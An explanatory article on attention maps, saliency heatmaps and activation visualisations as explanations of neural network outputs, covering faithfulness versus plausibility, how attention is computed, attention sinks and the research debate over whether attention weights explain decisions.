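# Attention maps, heatmaps and activation visualisations as explanations of AI decisions for non-experts

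## What attention maps, heatmaps and activation visualisations are

Attention maps, saliency heatmaps and activation visualisations are pictures that software computes from the inner workings of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current image-recognition and language systems. Developers and vendors offer them as explanations. Each picture appears next to or on top of the network's output and is meant to show people with no training in machine learning why the network produced that output. The pictures belong to a research field called explainable AI, but people wanted programs to explain their outputs before the field existed. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had an explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Neural networks are harder to explain because nobody can find the reason for an output by reading millions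 of numbers.

### A chest X-ray with a coloured overlay

Suppose a hospital runs a chest X-ray through such a network. The screen shows the word "pneumonia", perhaps a percentage, and the X-ray with a patch of red and yellow over the lower right lung. In 2022, Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* described clinical practices that already relied on such overlays as a quality check on chest X-ray software.

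A doctor looking at the screen might conclude that the output depended on the lower right lung, that the network detected consolidation there (air spaces filled with fluid or pus), and that this led it to output "pneumonia". The doctor might also conclude that the output is probably right, because a radiologist would have looked in the same place.

If the method behind it works, the overlay directly shows only which regions mattered to the output. It doesn't show whether the network responded to a hazy texture, overall brightness, the edge of a rib or a tube lying across the lung. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, demonstrates this with a photograph of a dog, where the overlays of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people have to guess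 what the model found in the highlighted region, and their guess may not match what the model uses.

Researchers also make this guess, sometimes without saying that it is one. *A hybrid dense convolutional network and fuzzy inference system for pneumonia diagnosis* takes warm colours over the lower and central lung fields to suggest that the model has learned to focus on consolidation. *EpistoNet*, a paper on a COVID-19 detector, calls it "obvious" from the heatmap that the model focuses on lung opacities. Both readings may be correct, but a network that responded to something else in the same part of the lung would produce much the same colours.

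The doctor learns even less from the overlay about why the finding counts as pneumonia. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from fever, cough and blood tests as well as from the X-ray. In the network, "pneumonia" is the name of an output, which training raised for images that people had labelled "pneumonia". For deciding whether to believe the output, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, recommends uncertainty estimates, which measure how reliable a prediction is, not what it depended on.

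Sometimes, though, location is enough. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* describes a network that identifies pacemaker models on X-rays, including two that most expert cardiologists have difficulty telling apart. The overlay highlighted the part of the device where the two differ most clearly, and once someone had pointed it out, people found them easy to distinguish. Unlike most hazy patches of lung, the highlighted region contained one small, visible feature that people could check themselves.

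### Units, scores and gradients

A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many units. A unit takes numbers from the layer below, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a single number, its activation. The bottom layer receives the pixels of the X-ray (or the words of a text) as numbers. The top layer produces an output score for each possible answer, and the screen typically shows the answer with the highest score.

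The gradient measures how sensitive a score is to a small change in the input. If raising the brightness x of one pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score S from 2.000 to 2.003, the gradient of S with respect to x is about 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3. This describes the effect of tiny changes around this particular image. It does not show how the score would change if the whole patch of lung looked different.

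### Three kinds of picture

**Attention maps.** Many networks, including those behind language models, contain attention mechanisms, which mix information from different parts of the input in proportions that the network recalculates each time. An attention map displays those proportions, called attention weights. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes how many researchers saw the weights as a ready-made explanation because they connect the input to the rest of the network and training shapes them for the task.

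A **saliency heatmap**, or heatmap for short, is a colour overlay showing the estimated influence of each pixel or word in the input on one output score. The X-ray overlay above is an example. Some methods use gradients to estimate this influence, while others hide parts of the image and record how the score changes. Grad-CAM, among the most common methods in radiology, uses gradients at a late layer of the network, so its patches are coarse.

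An **activation visualisation** shows what makes a unit inside the network respond. It is either an image optimised to activate the unit strongly or a set of real examples that do so. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that the optimised images became famous for their dream-like look and were also used in art.

An activation visualisation shows what a unit in the model responds to, such as hazy texture, and is the same for every patient's X-ray. To use it to explain one diagnosis, someone would also have to show that the unit was active on that patient's X-ray and that the pneumonia score depended on it. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the model's general behaviour global. Heatmaps are local explanations, and attention maps are mostly used as local explanations too.

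Papers use these names loosely. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classifies Grad-CAM heatmaps as "attention", and the figure with Rudin's husky and flute is labelled "attention maps" although the text discusses saliency. The difference matters because the network uses attention weights while computing its answer, whereas a saliency score is an estimate about the network, produced by a separate method.

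A heatmap is a post hoc explanation, meaning that it is computed for a model that was not built to be understandable. The alternative is a model whose workings people can follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules, and Rudin argues that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions. Attention falls between the two, because the weights are part of the model but the model as a whole remains opaque. Some researchers have treated attention as "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers have to test this claim, like any other, before anyone relies on it.

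### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is also the usual reference for the most important distinction in the subject, between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness, which some studies call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose the pneumonia score came from a marker that one hospital's machine prints in the corner of its films, and that this hospital treats many pneumonia patients. Such a cue, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a proper reason for it, is called a shortcut. A heatmap that coloured the lung would be plausible but unfaithful. It would be far more useful to see the marker coloured, which would be faithful though implausible, because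 that would expose the fault. The radiologists' review considers the plausible but unfaithful heatmap more worrying, since nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking.

In one example from Martens and colleagues, a bank explains a loan refusal by citing "employment stability", which its model does not use. The applicant would find this believable. In another, a rejected applicant with no technical background receives the output of SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the score. The numbers might all be accurate, but the applicant could do nothing with them. It would be more useful to tell the applicant that $200 more income would have secured the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output.

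Complete faithfulness would defeat the purpose of an explanation. Bibal and colleagues observe that if intelligibility did not matter, the most faithful explanation would be the black-box model itself. Rudin turns this point into an objection, arguing that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and that a reader who cannot tell where has no grounds to trust any of it. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation loses information but draw a milder conclusion. Because critics will always find a counterexample, they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, and to ask whether that is good enough for the intended use.

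The milder view seems more reasonable for research, but it helps a doctor only if somebody can supply the measurement, which remains difficult. Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. As recently as November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* described faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

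Asking experts whether a heatmap looks right does not test whether it reflects the model's computation. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correctly classified images and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. This is a good score for plausibility, which the study said it was measuring, but it is no evidence of faithfulness because the clinicians could not see the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

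A more demanding test of what people learn is forward simulation, in which a person sees new inputs, often with explanations, and predicts the model's output. It measures what the person can do, which may differ from what they feel they have understood. But success with an explanation does not prove that the explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting wrong outputs, even though none of the heatmaps would accurately show what the model did.

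### Who reads the picture

How useful an explanation is depends on what the reader has to do with it, which differs among at least four kinds of reader.

Developers want to find and fix faults. They understand how the model works, and when a picture makes them suspect a fault, they can test the suspicion by changing the training data and retraining the model. Even an odd or partial picture can give them a useful lead.

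Domain professionals, such as radiologists, judges or loan officers, are experts in their own field but usually not in machine learning. They have to decide in each case how far to rely on a model's output. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes their need as making informed decisions "with appropriate trust", which in practice means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. According to *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022), they may not need any insight into the technical workings and want explanations in the terms of their field. For a radiologist, those terms include consolidation and effusion.

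Lay users, such as someone who photographs a mole with a phone app, have no special knowledge of the task or the technology. They often have to decide whether to use the system at all, and *Information That Matters* (2024) studies what people new to AI need to know to make that decision.

The person affected by a decision may never see the screen. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies, lists this person separately as the "AI subject". A refused applicant or a defendant wants to contest the decision or learn how to get a different one. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions. An explanation of the model answers only the first question, but the applicant may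 well have meant the second.

The roles can overlap, since a patient may also be a radiologist. Dividing people into developers and "non-experts" is also too simple. The radiologist and the phone user both lack training in machine learning, but only the radiologist can notice that a highlighted shadow is a normal heart border.

### Two links that must both hold

For any of these readers to learn about the model from a picture, the picture must reflect the model, and the reader must draw the right conclusion from it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a large literature examines the link from model to picture, while the link from picture to reader is largely untested. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar separation by listing "explanation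 accuracy" and "meaningful" as distinct principles. It warns that the two can conflict, since a detailed, accurate explanation may be hard for its audience to follow, and a brief, clear one may leave out much of the process. It also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision; for example, a perfectly faithful heatmap can accompany a wrong diagnosis.

Interpreting a heatmap also takes several steps, which *See What I Mean?* (2025) traces for a heatmap on a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The viewer notices the most prominent red region, recalls what red means in a heatmap, and then uses knowledge of the model, the training images and the explanation method to interpret it. A doctor looking at the pneumonia overlay knows a great deal about lungs but typically little about the model, its training images or the explanation method.

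Some readers assume that a system's answer is correct if its attention map highlights the relevant part of the image. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reports a study in which people predicted whether a system that answers questions about images would be right. Their predictions were correct 57.18% of the time without any explanation and 56.87% of the time with attention maps. Participants believed the system when its attention fell on the relevant part of the image, but a network can give weight to the right region and still get the answer wrong.

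Baer and colleagues tested the two links together, using artificial data and a simulated classifier so they knew the true reason for each output. Their 200 participants saw curves with highlighted stretches and predicted the classifier's decisions. When the highlighting overlapped the true region by only 70% or 55%, people predicted less accurately than with perfect highlighting, so faithfulness mattered. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used.

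## How an attention map is computed and what it leaves out

Making an attention map takes little extra computation, because the network already calculates its attention weights and software only has to store them and turn them into colours. Researchers dispute whether the weights can explain a decision. Part of the difficulty is that the map shows only the weights, which are one component of a longer calculation.

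### Inside one attention head

Most current attention maps come from transformers, the type of network used in language models and many image classifiers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words in a text, small square patches in an image) and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. An attention head is a component that updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens.

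To do this, the head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices learned in training, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes the query as the information a token needs. The head compares that query with the key of every token by taking their dot product: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It then divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, so that long vectors don't produce enormous scores. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Finally the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions. In one line:

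Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the tokens' queries, keys and values. An attention map shows the softmax part and leaves out V.

Suppose a network has to classify the review "not good." as positive or negative. One head updates a special classification token, whose final vector determines the answer. The head's scaled scores are 2.77 for the full stop, 1.10 for "not" and 0 for "good". Raising e to these powers gives about 16, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 20, gives weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

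Suppose that, at full weight, the value vectors for the full stop, "not" and "good" would add 0.05, −4 and 2 to the "positive" score. After weighting, the head adds 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the full stop, 0.15 × −4 = −0.60 for "not" and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 for "good". The total is −0.46, so the head pushes the answer towards "negative", almost entirely because of "not". The full stop is by far the brightest token on the map, although it contributes least to the score. No colour scheme for the weights could show that "not" and "good" push the score in opposite directions, because attention weights are never negative.

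### What the weights multiply

*From Tokens To Agents* states that a token with a high weight "contributes heavily" to the result. This common description holds only if the value vectors are of similar size.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues checked this in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length (norm) of the vector that each weight multiplies. For separators, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to multiply short vectors and the two largely cancelled out. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that barely appeared in the weights.

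*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for long inputs, infinitely many different attention maps can produce exactly the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries. When an input has appreciably more tokens than that, some value vectors are combinations of others, so weight can move between them without changing the weighted sum. The paper proposes "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator token.

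### The rest of the layer

The layer adds a head's output to the token's old vector, whose route around the attention heads is called the residual path. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. The average share was 97.1% when they counted only BERT's attention weights, but 18.8% when they also counted the value vectors, the residual path and the rescaling step that follows. An attention map therefore makes the exchange between tokens in each layer look far more important than it is.

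Even that calculation leaves out the feed-forward layer, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately after the attention step. Attention weights don't show what this layer does.

The exchange between positions still accumulates over many layers. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each later vector in BERT. A word's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. These figures are not on the same scale as the 18.8%, because Brunner and colleagues add up every word's influence separately, whereas the other method measures the length of a combined vector, in which contributions can cancel. A simple learned transformation could still recover the original word from 93% of the final vectors, so a word can usually be identified from its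 vector even when most of the influence on that vector comes from other positions. But when a map of the last layer shows a bright square labelled "good", the label only identifies the position, and the vector there may have been influenced as much by "not".

### Which map the user sees

BERT-base produces 144 attention maps for every input, one for each head in each layer, but a user usually sees only one. Somebody has chosen a single head or averaged several, and a different choice can produce a very different map.

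Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They then replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. This gave them an independent ranking of the words to compare with the attention weights, which they averaged over heads. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third (slightly worse than chance) and 0.29 in the last. It varied widely between sentences.

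Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) used attention in a translation system to match English words with their German sources, then compared the matches with human ones. The error rate was 29.8% in the best layer and 68.5% on average across layers. Multiplying the weights by vector lengths reduced these figures to 25.0% and 60.4%, so choosing the right layer mattered much more than correcting the weights. The layers also differed in which word they matched. While the system was producing "student" after "a", early layers gave most weight to the German for "a" and later layers to the German for "student".

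Heads differ too, and the same head can behave differently on different inputs. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces maps of one head in the language model Llama 2 that has varied patterns on computer code but puts nearly all its weight on the first token when the input is a Wikipedia article. Averaging across heads can hide one that matters. If one head out of twelve gives "not" a weight of 0.90 and the other eleven give it 0.02, the average is 0.09, which makes "not" look unimportant.

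For images, an attention map usually shows the weight that the classification token gives to each patch in the last layer, averaged over heads. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention, but some of the networks it examines have no classification token, so their maps show the average weight that each patch receives from all the others. Both kinds of picture are called attention maps, though they measure different things.

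### Attention sinks

The bright full stop in the worked example is typical of real maps. It is an attention sink, a token or image patch that receives a very large share of attention but contributes little information. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that high attention alone doesn't make a token a sink.

According to the survey, the first token often receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. The figure appears to come from *From Attention to Activation*, by Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024). They also describe it as a share of heads in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they write that tokens give the most weight to the first token "up to 98% of the time", and their measure counts every pairing of a token with a head. The 98% figure is best read as the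 top of a range. For GPT2-Medium, an older and smaller model, they report that the first token receives the most attention in 76% of pairings and takes 52% of all attention.

The usual explanation is the softmax. A head may specialise in something that the current input doesn't contain, but its weights still have to sum to 1. If three tokens all score −3, a poor match, softmax gives each a weight of one third, just as it would if all three scored +3. A head can avoid adding irrelevant material by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In models that generate text, the first token suits this role because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the first is available to all of them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors were much smaller than those of other tokens.

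Kaul and colleagues tested the explanation by adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than 1. Three scores of −3 then give weights of about 0.04 each. In otherwise identical GPT-2 models, the change cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% with no loss of performance. When they instead let the first ten tokens attend to one another, the sink moved to the fifth token.

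Ran-Milo's paper proves that some tasks require a sink in softmax models. In one, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero otherwise. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost without error has to put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. A version of attention whose weights need not sum to 1 can solve the same task without a sink.

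The brightness of the first word in an attention map tells readers little about that word. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel found that later tokens in a text gave an average of 56% of their attention to the first position in layers 4 to 11. Erasing the first token's identity left this average unchanged, but it fell to under 2% when they replaced the signal that marks the token's position with the signal for the second position.

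Translation systems have sinks as well. NLLB-200 is a model from Meta that translates between 200 languages, and its cross-attention weights connect each word of the translation to the words of the source sentence. People often read these weights as showing which source word produced which translated word. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, ran 1,000 English sentences through the model into each of four African languages and added up the weights by type of token. Ordinary words and word pieces received 16.5% of the attention for Swahili, 13.3% for Somali, 9.4% for Kikuyu and 9.2% for Luo. Special tokens, mainly the marker at the end of the sentence, took 78 to 87%. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of ordinary words at 30 to 35%, which doesn't fit its own breakdown.)

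Using the Luo figures, each token in a sentence with 20 ordinary tokens would receive an attention weight of about 0.005 on average, while the end marker could receive more than 0.8. On a linear colour scale, the reader would see a bright end marker and 20 tokens that look blank.

### Bright patches in empty sky

Similar artefacts appear in transformers that process images. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported isolated bright spots in attention maps, often in plain background. In DINOv2, the model they studied most closely, about 2% of patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest.

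These patches had lost much of the information about their own part of the image. A simple classifier could identify a normal patch's position 41.7% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time for a long-vector patch. The long-vector patches did carry information about the whole image. A classifier given a single patch vector named the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy for long vectors and 17.1% for normal ones. The researchers concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information. A user who sees a bright square of sky might think the network relied on the sky, when the square may hold information about the whole image, including the aeroplane.

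They fixed this by training the networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The long vectors disappeared from the patches and the maps became smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieves a similar effect without retraining by editing the activity of the neurons that create the long vectors. The cleaner maps are not necessarily more complete, because a register has no location and an overlay on the image therefore cannot show how much attention it received.

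The problem is also less uniform than the first study suggested. Baxevanakis and colleagues found long-vector patches in smaller models too, and found that the attention map of one version of DINOv2 had a dominant bright spot whose vector was not unusually long. A method that removes long vectors may leave such spots in place.

### Repairing the map

Several repairs keep the network as it is and change the picture. For the review "not good.", three of them would display the following numbers, assuming that the length of each value vector matches the size of its effect on the score:

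| Token | Weight alone | Weight × vector length | Sink filtered out | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.80 | 0.04 | removed | 0.04 |
| "not" | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.60 |
| "good" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the word's vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020, ranks the words correctly. But a length is never negative, so the reader still can't tell that "not" counted against a positive answer. In a real network, a vector can also be long in directions that don't affect the answer.

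A simpler method is filtering. Mutisya and Mugane set the weights of special tokens, language tags and punctuation to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This revealed patterns of word order that the end marker had hidden. But rescaling magnifies whatever is left. If a head puts 99% of its weight on a sink because it has nothing to contribute, filtering multiplies the remaining 1% by a hundred, and the head's weights look as strong as any other's. The method also assumes that punctuation never matters, which is doubtful for question marks.

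Attention rollout, introduced by Abnar and Zuidema, addresses the mixing across layers. It averages the heads in each layer and accounts for the residual path by replacing the weight matrix W with 0.5W + 0.5I. The identity matrix I assigns each token entirely to itself. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. If the classification token gives a weight of 0.4 to some position, and that position gives 0.5 to "not" in the layer below, this path contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the weight on "not". Rollout adds the contributions from all such paths.

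On the singular-or-plural task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the word-replacement test from 0.29 to 0.71. The improvement was much smaller for a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, where the maps' correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

One weakness of rollout is its half-and-half split, which implies that about 49% of each new vector in BERT comes from other tokens, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured 18.8% in 2021. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it shows the full stop as bright, just as the attention map does. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore warns that words such as "influence" describe the rollout calculation, not what happens to the network's vectors.

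A more basic limit is that rollout never uses the network's answer, so it cannot show why the network gave that answer and not another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout produces the same map whichever class scores highest. On a chest X-ray, the map could not separate the evidence for pneumonia from the evidence against it. In models that generate text, Abnar and Zuidema expected rollout to favour early tokens without a correction. *AtMan* (2023) tried an adapted version on a generative model that takes images and found large artefacts at the last two patches instead.

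Gradient-weighted attention takes the model's output into account by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output score with respect to that weight. In the worked example, those gradients are 0.05, −4 and 2, so the method recovers the true products, including their signs. The products are exact because the example is a plain sum. In a deep network, they are only approximations, and the result again depends on how the method combines heads and layers. *GMAR* (2025), for instance, uses gradients to decide how much each head should count in a rollout. The display also matters, because a version that dropped negative products would leave "good" as the brightest word in "not good."

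The remaining approach is to build networks that don't form sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each head, which multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. A head with nothing to contribute can then shrink its output directly. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 from 83% to 4%, while performance improved slightly. This doesn't help with models already in use, and one fix may not work for every design, since Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel found that each component behind GPT-2's sink is missing from some other model that still has a sink.

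In a model with gating, the map also leaves out the gate's effect, because the gate acts after the head has applied its attention weights. If the head in the worked example had a gate set to 0.01, its effect on the score would shrink from −0.46 to −0.0046, but the map would look the same.

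## Whether attention weights show why a model decided

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention maps pick out the words that mattered to a model's decision, which a map could do even if it left out most of the network's calculation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) pointed out that papers routinely presented highly weighted words as responsible for a model's output, although as far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally tested this claim. They reasoned that if it were true, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output.

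### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace tested small text models of a kind common at the time. In these models, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, which also carries information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer assigns each vector a weight, and the model computes its answer from the weighted average. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a text.

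They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting one word changes the output. For IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between weights and gradients was 0.37. At that value, two rankings put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Across all datasets, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores.

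Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a definitive account of the model. A long text also contains many irrelevant words, and their ranking by importance is mostly noise. But that noise should also have weakened the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and in nearly every dataset those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out scores.

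To test whether different weights would change the output, the researchers kept every word's vector unchanged and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. In one negative review, the weights highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time". Shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The researchers then used an automated search to look for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. For this review, they found a set that highlighted "was" instead. Such alternatives existed for a large share of the texts. The main exception was discharge summaries that the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few telling words decide those cases.

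The recurrent network probably explains much of this, because it mixes information from surrounding words into each word's vector. Suppose that, after it processes "what a waste of time", every word's vector is so negative that it would contribute −3 to the score if it received all the attention. The attention weights sum to 1, so the total is −3 whichever words they favour. When Jain and Wallace instead used a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

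### Erasing what enters the attention layer

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested a weaker claim, that attention weights identify the most important vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews. For each text, they set one or more attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the answer changed.

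Erasing the vector with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, so the weights did carry some information. But in the networks that Serrano and Smith report most fully, which weighted whole sentences, neither erasure changed the answer in about 84 to 90% of texts. This may be partly because texts repeat information. If a question mentions sport in three sentences, and any one of them is enough to classify it, erasing one doesn't change the answer, even though each is a good reason for it.

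They therefore also erased vectors one at a time, from the highest attention weight down, until the answer changed, then repeated this in the order given by gradients. In every network that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the answer sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the explanation that the weights can be informative about vectors, but that mixed vectors can't be reliably traced back to words.

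### Four tests in reply

In August 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce those weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and a great many sets of 179 weights can lead to the same single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own.

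Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test gives every word the same weight. If a network does just as well that way, its learned weights cannot explain much. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the network finds. Uniform weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDb. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 for 20 Newsgroups, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations came from 20 Newsgroups, so those correlations provide little evidence about networks that need their learned attention weights to perform well.

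Because training starts from random numbers, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of each network from different starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. For single sentences from film reviews, the weights hardly changed. For discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable. But this variation also weakens the case for attention as an explanation. In slides on the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention may be a bad explanation if trained models can differ in their weights while giving similar predictions.

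The most demanding test trains a whole network, called the adversary, to imitate the original network's predictions with different attention weights. Its training minimises

difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights,

where a larger λ rewards stranger weights. With λ = 0.001, the IMDb adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original network. Its weights differed from the original ones by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. So a real network can produce very different weights and perform just as well, at least for film reviews. For diabetes, the same setting lowered F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights were often easy to manipulate, but that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy.

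Finally, they froze the weights from each network and used them in a simpler model that sees every word in isolation. Its F1 scores depended on where the weights came from:

| Dataset | Uniform weights | Simple model's own weights | Original network's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
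| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself, so they were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were usually a poor guide. (For anaemia, they had stayed closer to the originals.)

But this test measures whether the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, not whether the network relied on those words. The adversary may have carried the meaning of "waste" over to the vector for "was" and used it there. Its high weight on "was" would then correctly show which vector it used, but would not help a model that sees only the word "was".

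### Whether a second explanation refutes the first

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected on logical grounds that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation. If a pupil gets 12 by multiplying 3 by 4, that is still how the pupil got the answer, even though 7 + 5 also makes 12. Similarly, the network computed its output with one particular set of attention weights, and the existence of another set that would have given the same output does not rule out the first set as an explanation.

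This supports treating attention weights as a record of one step in the calculation, but people who look at a highlighted word usually want to know whether the decision depended on it. In Jain and Wallace's experiment, the output often did not depend on how the weights were distributed across the words. It may still have depended on the word "waste", because shuffling the weights leaves the word in the text and its influence in the neighbouring vectors. Testing that would require changing the word itself.

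The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace accepted that several explanations might each be sufficient, but thought a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, analysing those weights has not shown how its inputs lead to its outputs. They also advised against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision.

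### The case for using something else

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention weights to explain a prediction. The papers in the dispute mostly concerned which input words were most relevant to a prediction, and researchers had designed saliency methods to answer that question. These methods typically trace the whole calculation from the input words to the chosen output, whereas attention weights describe one point in it. Critics were even testing attention by comparing it with gradients, so they could have used the gradients as the explanation instead. Attention is not much more convenient either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network.

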